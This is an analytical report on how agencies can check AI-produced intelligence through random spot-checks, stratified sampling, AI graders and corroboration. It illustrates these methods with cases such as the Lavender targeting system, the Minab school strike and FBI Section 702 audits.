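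Investigating people can also harm them. Suppose an AI screens a million travellers for 10 weapons couriers, using a pattern that wrongly flags 1 in every 1,000 innocent people. It would flag about 1,000 innocent people. Even if it also flagged every courier, only about 1 in 100 of the people flagged would be a courier. Discreetly checking existing records on them might be reasonable, but searching all their homes would not be. Hughes and colleagues excluded the use of AI to justify investigations or warrants from their study.

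One argument for going further and using such patterns as evidence is that British standards require analysis to be comprehensive. Hughes and colleagues argue that leaving out available AI tools could breach that requirement if the tools reveal things people would miss. Another argument is that human judgment can't be fully inspected either. Dstl points out that experts often have intuitive knowledge they can't easily express in logical terms. If agencies accept an experienced analyst's hunch as part of an assessment, it may seem inconsistent to reject a pattern with a better record.

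McMahon takes the stricter view that analysts must be able to recreate an AI tool's findings and explain how the tool reached them, and must remain accountable for the analysis. O'Neil and colleagues likewise insist that a person must be responsible for the conclusion. An analyst with a hunch can at least answer questions about it and take responsibility if it proves wrong.

The objection is strongest when the AI's result is the only basis for a judgment. It is weaker when the agency has tested the pattern on new events, because analysts can cite the dated predictions and their outcomes even if they can't explain why the pattern works. In the example, two successful predictions would justify mentioning family visits as supporting evidence of another departure, as long as analysts also state the pattern's record, but would not justify an attack on the garrison.

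If nobody can name an event that would count against a pattern, the agency can't learn whether the pattern is false and should leave it out of assessments. The agency should also leave out a pattern that has failed its tests. If mentions of family visits repeatedly increase while the troops stay in barracks, analysts should drop the pattern, however well it fitted the first four departures.

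## Where have such checks been used or required, and with what result?

The result of the best-known random spot-check on an AI in intelligence work reportedly led the Israeli army to stop checking individual cases. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war, describes software called Lavender that marked people as suspected militants.

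### Lavender

The officers said Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At first the army used it only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, which began in October 2023, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They concluded that it was right about 90 percent of the time, and the army then approved its sweeping use. Officers no longer had to ask why Lavender had marked someone, or look at the raw intelligence.

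One senior officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a female target was probably a mistake. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people. At that rate, one person could check them all in about 26 eight-hour shifts.

The Israeli army denied this account in its reply to the Guardian. It calls the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and says the army uses no AI that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. But the officers described what happened in practice, and a directive can't show whether analysts examined each target or how long they spent on it.

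*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders can't fully judge the disputed reports unless the army opens its systems. The wider press coverage also adds less support than it seems to. Ynetnews, an Israeli outlet, repeats the account of the random sample and the 90 percent figure, but it cites the Guardian, which had received the same six officers' testimony from +972's reporter.

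The officers' accounts of the timing are hard to reconcile too. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs, which would put most of it before the sample. Another said tens of thousands of marked people went into the army's tracking software a few weeks into the war.

### How far a 90 percent result goes

If the officers are right, the sample was a reasonable way to estimate how often Lavender was wrong about the people it marked. Suppose staff checked 300 names and confirmed 270 as militants. The share of all marked people who were militants would probably be between 86 and 93 percent, so between about 2,600 and 5,100 of the 37,000 people marked would not be militants. But the check would identify only the 30 wrong names in the sample. To find the others, someone had to look at each case, and the army had reportedly stopped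 requiring that.

The senior officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. The 20-second check, which confirmed that the target was male, would not have caught any of these.

The 90 percent figure also depends on what counted as correct. The checkers judged affiliation with Hamas, and one officer asked whether that included someone who had left the group, or who helped it without receiving a salary. Another, who had worked with the data scientists, said the training data included civil defence workers. Checkers who used an equally loose definition would have counted Lavender as correct when it marked a civil defence worker. If they relied on the same phone records as Lavender, they could also have failed to notice that a phone had passed to someone else.

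A result for one threshold doesn't apply to another. The senior officer said that on days with too few targets, the army attacked people with lower ratings. Suppose 90 percent of the 20,000 people above the original threshold were militants, and a lower threshold added 17,000 people, of whom 60 percent were militants. The number of wrongly marked people would rise from 2,000 to 8,800, or 24 percent of the longer list. The army would have needed a new sample from the added names.

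The staff also learned nothing about the militants Lavender missed, because they sampled only people it had marked. They would have needed to sample people it had not marked as well.

Some officers defended the system. The senior officer trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another argued that the army has no time in war to build a case against every junior militant, so it has to accept a margin of error. The first argument has some merit, because human analysts also make mistakes, and a fair comparison would need their error rate on similar targets. But in earlier wars the army had approved such strikes on only a few dozen senior figures. If people and software both had a 10 percent error rate, a list of 50 would contain about five mistakes and a list of 37,000 about 3,700.

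A list that is 90 percent right would be excellent for deciding whom to investigate, but it is a poor basis for bombing someone's home, because nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. The officers said the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, so one wrong name could lead to the deaths of a whole family.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

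Initial military reviews indicated within a week that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July CNN report. The government had still not publicly accepted responsibility in September.

The error began years before the war. American intelligence had classified the site as an Iranian naval facility, and part of it later became a school. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, says that people reviewed the building several times but no one updated the database. Air Force Times notes that by the time of the strike, the school had a website and was active on social media.

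Cohen's sources said that databases also contained more general warnings about severely outdated intelligence on potential targets in Iran, and that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were part of the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets.

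AI's role is less clear. The military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and strike planning in one program. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before Maven. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Anthropic's Claude was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

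Officials told the newspaper that the error was probably human and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported much the same. Later accounts gave AI a larger role. Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry in September, and *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarised its findings. Despite the headline, the investigators listed overreliance on AI as one of several causes, alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts.

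The two accounts can both be true. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report on the American coverage, says that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. If so, the original error was human, but some staff were relying on Maven to catch it.

A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. In October, Palantir's chief technology officer said the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI, with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). By November, Palantir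 was stressing civilian protection in its pitch to Washington, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

Most of what the public knows comes from anonymous officials. The investigating officer submitted a report to Central Command in April, but an official told CNN that the case needed further examination because the failures went back years. As of early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that usually follows a notable strike. One official said the inquiry was meant to replace that review, but another source said the two could have run at the same time.

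Lawmakers demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would hold them until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

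### Which check could have caught the old record?

A basic spot-check would probably have passed the Minab record, because the software's output would match the database if both said "naval facility".

A better checking form would also ask how old the input is and whether anyone has confirmed it recently. Checkers who read 100 of the 1,000 first-day targets would then have seen whether old records were common. If a fifth of the records were more than five years old, the sample would contain about 20 of them, which is enough reason to stop and review the whole list. But the sample would have had only a 10 percent chance of including the school. And Cohen's sources say commanders already knew that much of the intelligence was old, so another warning might not have changed their decision.

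Corroboration had a much better chance of saving the school. A recent satellite image, the school's website or an ordinary online map could each have contradicted the record, and none of them was built from the military's target database. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts now want software to compare targets automatically with services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person.

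The wording of the question would have mattered. The school stood next to a naval base, so someone who asked whether there was a military site at that location could have received an accurate "yes". It would have been more useful to ask what each building was currently used for. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photos with older ones.

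American targeting doctrine includes a similar check, target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target but is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it. At half an hour per target, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 63 people for one day. That would be difficult during a battle, but much easier for a list that planners had prepared in advance.

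### Samples of FBI searches

Governments have more experience checking samples of human work. One of the closest precedents comes from Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. This material includes many conversations with Americans. The FBI may search it for an American's name or phone number only if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

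Justice Department lawyers checked samples of past searches against this standard and found many that did not meet it. In 2021 the FBI changed its systems so that staff had to opt in to searching the Section 702 material, which many of them had previously searched by default. It also required a lawyer's approval for large batches of search terms. The FBI's internal auditors later reported that 82 percent of the searches they examined from before the changes complied with the rules, compared with 96 percent of those from afterwards.

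The number of FBI searches for Americans fell even more, from roughly 3 million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023, by the government's count. Part of the drop had nothing to do with the reforms, because a single investigation of foreign hacking accounted for about 1.9 million of the 2021 searches. In April 2024 Congress required the Justice Department to audit every FBI search for an American within 180 days, which was practical only because the number of searches had fallen so much.

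This precedent is encouraging in one respect, because the samples revealed a common cause that the FBI could fix in its software. If an agency's linguists keep finding the same omission in AI summaries, the agency could likewise change a prompt or filter instead of correcting reports one at a time.

But the same programme shows how an average can hide a large group of related errors. An FBI analyst ran a batch search on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and the Justice Department concluded that only eight of the search terms had enough connection to foreign influence to justify the search. A sample that missed this batch would have made the FBI's error rate look much lower than it was.

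The list auditors sample from can also have gaps. In October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general described a filter in an FBI system that let users pull up communications involving particular people. The system had not logged uses of this filter as searches, so auditors working from the log could not have selected them. An AI that silently skips reports would create a similar gap in an intelligence agency's samples.

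The FBI auditors also had an easier task than linguists who check AI summaries of foreign texts. The auditors could apply a legal standard and ask employees to explain their searches, while a linguist has to decide what the AI should have noticed.

### The CIA's retractions

The CIA made 19 retractions and revisions in February 2026 after the President's Intelligence Advisory Board examined hundreds of finished analytical reports. An internal review led by Michael Ellis supported the board's conclusions.

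The 19 reports don't give an error rate, because the CIA announcement doesn't include the exact number of reports the board read or how it chose them. If the board had drawn 300 at random, 19 would be about 6 percent, and if it had drawn 900, about 2 percent. If it looked for reports on subjects where it already suspected problems, neither percentage would apply to the CIA's work in general.

The board's impartiality is also open to question. The president appoints its members, and President Trump had chosen Devin Nunes, a former Republican congressman, to chair it. The CIA released redacted versions of three of the reports, on women in white extremist movements, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and contraceptive shortages during the pandemic. All three subjects sharply divide American politics. According to the announcement, the reports deviated from "the President's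 expectations" that the CIA should remain independent of any audience, agenda or viewpoint.

The report on contraceptives dates from July 2020, during Trump's first term, so the choice of reports was not simply an attack on Democratic administrations. A report on a divisive subject can also be badly argued. But a reader can't tell whether the board would have judged a weak report on a less political subject as harshly.

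A random sample would have prevented the board from choosing which reports to grade, but the board could still have graded them unfairly. To prevent that, the CIA would need several graders with different views to score each report separately, against criteria they agreed on in advance. An agency checking its AI for political bias has the same problem, because the people who grade the AI's summaries also have political views.

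### What the rules require

The general US rules on analysis, ICD 203 and ICD 206, apply whether or not an analyst uses AI. Neither requires a second source for each AI finding or a random sample of the inputs.

The main rules written specifically for AI came from the Biden administration, which issued a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024, along with a framework for managing the risks. The framework barred agencies from distributing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers of this. It also banned using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless the AI was rigorously tested and trained people oversaw its use.

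For other uses that the framework classed as high-impact, agencies had to assess the risks, test the AI under realistic conditions, keep monitoring it and train staff not to rely on it too heavily. An agency could monitor the AI with random spot-checks, but the framework did not require them or set a sample size. Officials could waive some of the requirements.

In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the memorandum, and ordered a review of actions taken under it. The 2024 framework is therefore better evidence of what officials thought necessary at the time than of what binds agencies now. ODNI's 2020 ethics framework for AI is guidance that gives intelligence staff questions to consider, including how they will test a system and how often they will review it, and leaves the answers to them.

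Britain relies mostly on general laws about surveillance and personal data. Data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, but has exemptions for national security. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office inspects how the agencies use their surveillance powers, partly by reading a selection of their records. Inspectors mainly look for unlawful or unjustified surveillance, so they could miss an inaccurate AI summary of lawfully collected material.

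Privacy International, a British campaign group, argues in *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published on 3 November 2026, that intelligence agencies use AI with few guardrails and almost entirely in secret. The accompanying report identifies "serious gaps" in the Investigatory Powers Act, Britain's main surveillance law. The group wants stronger safeguards and bans on some uses, especially in automated decision-making.

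The group acknowledges that it had to rely on limited public information and on assumptions based on other countries' practices and on what AI tools can do. Its account of the law is therefore more reliable than its account of what the agencies do. Secrecy also prevents the agencies' defenders from citing published error rates or inspection results to show that the AI works well.

None of these American or British rules requires agencies to check a random sample of an AI's inputs or to find independent support for each finding, though classified policies may. The closest legal requirement is the 2024 rule on FBI searches, which requires a check of every search instead of a sample and covers what people searched for, not what an AI concluded.

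### Do the checks lead to better decisions?

Little published research covers where such checks have been used or what resulted. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 74 studies in July and found none that tested whether people who used AI-assisted intelligence decided faster or more accurately, or had a better sense of how likely they were to be right.

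Researchers paid more attention to producing intelligence than to checking it. Fourteen papers dealt mainly with collection and 12 with analysis, compared with six on verification and four on human review. Several papers recommended human oversight of AI agents, but none tested whether it worked.

There was also little evidence on errors. More than 20 studies named hallucination as a concern, but only one measured its rate in a complete system for open-source intelligence. That system, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a private collection of documents, hallucinated 4 percent of the time under favourable conditions. The rate could be quite different for a newer model or for material an adversary had tampered with.

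Results can also depend heavily on the kind of test. In one study, GPT-4o answered 91 percent of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity correctly, while human experts averaged 72 percent. Another study gave models a sequence of tasks based on the work of Microsoft's security analysts, from sorting 488 articles to drafting a full report. None of the models met the analysts' standards on the more complex parts. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, but a newer model's high score on a multiple-choice test would be no better evidence that it can write a sound report.

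Human reviewers did not always catch fake reports. In a small experiment, ten professional threat hunters were about as likely to believe fake reports on cyber threats as real ones. The fakes came from GPT-2, a 2019 model whose writing is crude by current standards.

Palmieri and colleagues selected the studies in their survey partly by expert judgment, so another team might have chosen a somewhat different set. The survey covered published work on open sources and cyber investigations, but intelligence agencies may have done better evaluations that they keep secret.

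An agency could run the missing experiment on closed cases by giving several teams of analysts the same AI findings, some of them wrong, and randomly assigning each team to work with spot-check results, corroboration, both or neither. Each team would recommend a decision, and the agency would compare the recommendations with what had happened. It should also record how long each team took, since a check that improves decisions may still take too long to be useful.

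## How should limited checking time be spent?

A linguist needs about five minutes to read a report and another minute to record a verdict. At six minutes per report, checking all 20,000 of the day's reports would take 2,000 hours, or about 286 people working seven hours each. Checking 300 takes 30 hours, a day's work for four to five people.

If the intake grows tenfold, to 200,000 reports a day, and the agency hires nobody, the share it checks falls from 1.5 percent to 0.15 percent. A sample of 300 with no errors still puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 1 percent, but that now allows for up to 2,000 faulty reports a day instead of 200. If critical errors also rise tenfold, from 4 a day to 40, the linguists will still catch at least one on about 6 percent of days, so they couldn't tell from their results that ten times as many were getting through.

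To keep checking 1.5 percent, the agency would need about 43 linguists. Few agencies could expect to have that many, and some civilian ones are losing staff. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the AI loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). A small team therefore has to choose carefully which reports it reads.

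### Checking some reports more often than others

In stratified sampling, the agency divides the reports into groups and draws a random sample from each. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 reports are used in the day's 200 findings, and those 1,000 contain two of the day's four critical errors. An ordinary random sample of 300 reports would include only about 15 of those 1,000.

If the agency instead takes 150 reports from the 1,000 and 150 from the other 19,000, each critical error behind a finding has a 15 percent chance of selection instead of 1.5 percent. The chance for each of the other two drops to about 0.8 percent. The chance of missing all four is 0.85² × 0.992², or about 71 percent, so the daily chance of catching at least one rises from about 6 percent to about 29 percent. (This assumes that the linguists notice every error they read.)

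The raw results would now be misleading, because reports behind findings make up half the sample but only a twentieth of the intake. Suppose the linguists find errors in 9 of the 150 reports behind findings (6 percent) and in 3 of the 150 others (2 percent). The raw rate is 12 in 300, or 4 percent. To get a fair estimate, the agency weights each group by its share of the intake:

(1,000 / 20,000) × 6% + (19,000 / 20,000) × 2% = 2.2%

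The even split makes this overall figure less precise, with a margin of error of about 2.1 percentage points compared with 1.7 for an ordinary random sample. The overall rate is most precise when the number of checks in each group is proportional to N√(p(1 − p)), where N is the size of the group and p is its error rate. That would mean only about 25 checks on reports behind findings. An agency that mainly wants to catch critical errors should accept the wider margin.

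Risk-weighted sampling gives each report its own chance of selection. A long report in a rare dialect might have a 10 percent chance, and a routine weather notice 0.5 percent. Each error the linguists find counts as 1 divided by that report's chance of selection, so an error in the long report counts as 10 errors and one in the weather notice as 200. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) uses this weighting to combine cheap and expensive graders. Its method requires every item to have some chance of being checked by the expensive grader, because weighting cannot account for reports that could never be selected.

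Very small chances of being checked also cause problems. If a report with a 1 in 10,000 chance were checked and found to contain an error, it would count as 10,000 errors, half the day's intake. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, a 2026 paper on rare failures in language models, concentrates its tests where failures are likely but includes some ordinary random draws to limit the weights. In the example, spending 100 of the 300 checks on random draws would give every report at least a 0.5 percent chance of being checked, so no error could count as more than 200.

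### Why some checks must stay random

If the agency used all 300 checks on reports behind findings, it would catch a critical error on 51 percent of days. But it would learn nothing about the 19,000 reports the AI had set aside, including the one about the harbour pilots' leave.

The agency may also be wrong about where the risk lies. If all four critical errors were among the 19,000 reports that seem safe, the even split would catch one on only about 3 percent of days, half as often as an ordinary random sample. The agency can discover this mistake only by checking some of those reports.

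*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a bad guess can worsen an estimate. The researchers studied 19 AI systems that answer questions and cite evidence, and tried to estimate how often people would judge that the evidence supported the answer. Each system had answered 1,000 questions, and the researchers limited themselves to 250 human verdicts. They grouped the answers by an automatic judge's score, then assigned more human checks to the groups where the scores seemed uncertain.

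For one system, this roughly halved the average squared error of the estimate compared with spreading the checks in proportion to group size. The human verdicts in its five lowest-scoring groups were all the same, so extra checks there would have been wasted. For another system, it increased the squared error by 72 percent. The judge was almost certain about the answers in the highest-scoring group, so the number of checks there fell from 25 to five. But people accepted only 77 percent of those answers.

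### Using an AI grader to stretch human verdicts

An AI grader can compare all 20,000 summaries with their originals, which no human team could do. Its verdicts are too unreliable to use alone, but prediction-powered inference combines them with a small number of human ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few real measurements. For the agency, it would work like this:

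1. The grader examines all 20,000 summaries and flags 1,200 of them, or 6 percent.
2. Linguists check 300 reports, drawn at random, without seeing the grader's verdicts. They find errors in 12, or 4 percent.
3. The agency looks up the grader's verdicts on the same 300. It flagged 15, or 5 percent, made up of nine of the 12 real errors and six false alarms. The grader's rate is therefore one percentage point too high.
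4. The agency subtracts that point, called the rectifier, from the 6 percent for the whole day and gets an estimate of 5 percent.

The margin of error at 95 percent confidence is

1.96 × √(V₁/n + V₂/N)

where V₁ is the variance of the gap between the grader's verdict and the linguist's, V₂ is the variance of the grader's verdicts, n is 300 and N is 20,000. The second term is tiny because N is so large, so the margin depends almost entirely on how often the grader and the linguists disagree. In this case it is about 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the linguists' verdicts alone.

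The 20,000 gradings therefore add little precision when used this way. The agency can get a more precise estimate by giving the grader less weight. It starts from the linguists' 4 percent and adds only part of the difference between the grader's rate for the whole day and its rate in the sample. The best weight here is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 4.6 percent and a margin of 1.7 points. Linguists working alone would have to check about 520 reports for the same precision.

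According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026), the share of human work saved with the best weight is roughly the square of the correlation between human and automatic scores. In the example, the squared correlation is 0.43, so about 170 human checks would be as useful as 300 without the automatic scores. Under this rule, high agreement does not guarantee any saving. A grader that passed every report would agree with the linguists 96 percent of the time but save no work.

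### The limit on what a grader can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that an AI judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at most halve the number of human verdicts needed. The limit applies to every method that gives an unbiased estimate from a random sample of yes-or-no verdicts.

A small example shows where the half comes from. Suppose the translating AI made errors in 12 of the 300 reports, and the grader misjudges 12 reports. At best, the grader flags all 12 real errors and 12 correctly translated reports, so half of its flags are false. The squared correlation is just under 0.5. If some of the grader's 12 mistakes are missed errors instead of false alarms, the correlation is lower.

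A better judge can save more, and if it makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two times the data to eight. But an agency with a much better model would normally use it to translate the reports, unless it was too slow or expensive. The exception matters most where checking is easier than doing the work. Checking may be easier for an invented destination, but probably not for an omission, which AI judges are poor at noticing.

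In practice, savings have been smaller. In Dorner and colleagues' tests, AI judges nearly doubled the value of the human data in some cases, but more than doubled it only when they graded much weaker models. The models tested date from 2024, but the proof doesn't depend on which models an agency uses. It also applies to human graders, so a junior linguist who makes as many mistakes as the AI could save at most half of a senior linguist's checks.

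Newer graders do not always match human judgment closely. In the 2026 paper *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68 percent of 39,716 comparisons between chatbot answers. If each side won about half the time, Gao and colleagues' rule implies a saving of only about 13 percent.

Another approach combines the grader with stratified sampling. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) reports considerably narrower margins of error when the accuracy of the grader or the model varies between subjects. Liu and colleagues found that most of the benefit may come from the grouping. Once they sorted items into ten groups by the grader's score and sampled each group in proportion to its size, even the best possible linear correction reduced the squared error by only another 1 to 5 percent. An agency could therefore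 skip the correction and use the grader's scores only to form groups. It shouldn't form too many, since with 100 human verdicts in one dataset, five score groups for each type of task worked better than ten.

Whichever method the agency chooses, it should not tune the grader on the same 300 verdicts used to correct the grader. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the method is valid only if the predictions are independent of those data. The agency should also be cautious about the margins when errors are rare. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) describes a method in which a model chooses the items for humans to label. It reports that on one dataset of rare events, the method's ranges contained the true value far less often than they should have.

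Prediction-powered inference also treats the linguists' judgments as correct. If they overlook an omission that the grader flagged, the calculation counts the correct flag as a false alarm and lowers the estimate. The agency still needs seeded errors to measure what its linguists miss.

### Which findings to corroborate

A better estimate of the error rate doesn't help an analyst decide whether a particular finding is true. If corroborating a finding takes an analyst three hours, all 200 would take 600 hours, or a day's work for about 86 people. A small team can corroborate only a few a day.

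The findings most worth checking are those that would change a decision, especially an irreversible one. A report that a port has cancelled its pilots' leave can go into the file with a note that it is uncorroborated, and later reports may settle the matter. A finding that a particular freighter is carrying missile parts needs a second source if a navy might board the ship because of it. Analysts should also ask whether any available source could contradict the finding, because time spent on a question that no source can answer is wasted.

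Analysts who choose which findings to check will tend to pick ones that surprise them. About once a week, the team should therefore pick a finding at random from those it would otherwise have accepted, and corroborate it.

### A daily plan for seven people

The following plan is for five linguists and two analysts, who have 49 working hours between them.

| Task | Number a day | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
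| Check reports behind findings, drawn at random | 150 of 1,000 | 15 |
| Check other reports, drawn at random | 150 of 19,000 | 15 |
| Check seeded errors | 15 | 1.5 |
| Read reports a second time | 35 | 3.5 |
| Sort findings by what depends on them | 200 | 2 |
| Corroborate findings | 4 | 12 |

The analysts sort the findings first thing in the morning, because another agency may take days to answer a request. The second readings cover every error a linguist has flagged and some reports a linguist has passed. The table does not include the seeded errors, which someone outside the team has to write.

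The whole plan takes less than 3 percent of the time that linguists would need to read everything.

The team also needs written rules for when to stop using the AI.

| What the team finds | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| A critical error, confirmed by a second reader | Searches recent reports of the same kind and warns the analysts who used them |
| Six or more errors in the 150 reports without findings | Goes back to the last version of the AI that passed, and looks for the cause |
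| Two findings in a week that seriously misstate their own reports | Passes on only findings that a linguist has traced to the originals |
| Reports missing from the AI's log | Holds all new findings until someone explains the gap |
| Linguists catch fewer than half of the seeded omissions in a month | Stops quoting an error rate for omissions and retrains the checkers |

The limit of six is based on the AI's usual error rate. If that rate is 1 percent, chance alone would produce six or more errors in 150 reports on about one working day in 240, or roughly once a year. If the rate rose to 4 percent, the chance of reaching the limit would be 56 percent on the first day and about 80 percent within two days.

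Stopping the AI altogether is hard because five linguists could read only about 420 of the 20,000 reports a day. The rules therefore depend on having a fallback, so the agency should keep the previous version of the model available and require this in its contract with the supplier. Tracing findings to their originals is slow but possible. At five reports per finding and six minutes per report, the linguists could trace 70 findings a day if they did nothing else.

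Running the old and new versions on the same reports before an update also saves checking time. Gao and colleagues found, on six machine translation datasets, that such paired comparisons were generally more efficient than giving each system different texts.

### Deadlines, secrecy and scarce linguists

The Cipher Brief points out that AI can produce a correlation in seconds, but an analyst may then wait hours or days to validate the sources. It gives the example of an ambassador who wants a validated assessment in the 30 minutes before a meeting. That is just enough time for one linguist to read the five reports behind a finding, but probably too little to get a new satellite image. The analyst could still tell the ambassador that a linguist has checked the translation and that no second source supports the claim. The analyst could also say how often the AI has misread similar reports in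 the past month, since the daily samples provide that figure in advance.

Some deadlines leave more time for checking than they seem to. The Cipher Brief reports that the recent American air campaign against Iran struck about 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Spending half an hour checking each target would take about 25 people a day on average, though far more on the first day.

Secrecy can leave part of the sample unread. Suppose 30 of 300 randomly drawn reports are in a compartment the linguists aren't cleared for, and they find three faulty reports among the other 270. The error rate in the sample is 1 percent if the 30 unread reports are all sound and 11 percent if they are all faulty. The agency could clear one linguist for the compartment, who would report only the number of checks and errors to the rest of the team. Using an AI grader there instead would not solve the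 problem, because the agency would have no human verdicts from the compartment to correct it with.

For some dialects, the agency may have only one linguist. That person would spend most of a day checking the 59 reports needed for a 5 percent limit on the dialect's error rate. The agency could spread those checks over a month, as long as neither the model nor the mix of reports changes. It could also borrow a linguist from an allied service, if it can share the reports.

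Managers may cause more trouble than any of these. They can easily count the findings their office produces, but nobody can count the bad decisions that checks prevented. Edmondson, a senior analyst in US naval intelligence, writes in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital platforms which reward speed and legibility make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain. Those pressures rarely cause an immediate error, so a manager who cuts the checking team may see no harm for months. Listing the number of reports checked beside the number of findings in every monthly summary would help. The person who can stop the AI should not work for someone whose promotion depends on its output.

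### When waiting costs more than the error

Checking can do more harm than good because it delays findings. A correct warning of an attack may be useless three hours later, and if most findings are right, checking mostly delays correct ones.

Whether to wait depends on what each mistake would cost. Let w be the chance that a finding is wrong and c the chance that a check would reveal this. Let A be the cost of acting on a false finding and D the cost of delaying a true one. Checking first is worthwhile if

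w × c × A > (1 − w) × D

If 10 percent of such findings are wrong and a check exposes 60 percent of those, checking before acting is worthwhile only when acting on a false finding would do more than 15 times as much harm as the delay. If a warning says a crowd may attack an embassy tonight, the agency should send it at once and check afterwards, because staff who stay indoors unnecessarily lose an evening, while a late warning could lead to deaths. A proposal to bomb a suspected missile workshop should usually be checked first, because the building will probably still be there tomorrow and nobody can undo a strike on the wrong one.

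The argument for speed is much weaker against spot-checks. Linguists can read their sample after the findings have gone out, so the checks take staff time but don't delay the findings. In the plan for seven people, at most four of the 200 findings are delayed for corroboration, and even those can go out marked as unconfirmed if the decision is urgent.

Checking takes time that the linguists could have spent on other translations. But half of their checks are full readings of reports that the AI had set aside, and anything important they find there can go straight to an analyst. A check can also stop an error that would otherwise recur every day. If a fault cuts off the end of 400 reports a day, finding it after two days instead of 30 prevents it from cutting off another 11,200.

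After several months of low, steady error rates, the agency could reasonably halve the routine sample and return to the full 300 whenever the model or the mix of reports changes. It should not stop checking altogether, because it needs recent checks to estimate w. Without w, it can't tell whether skipping a check is worth the risk.
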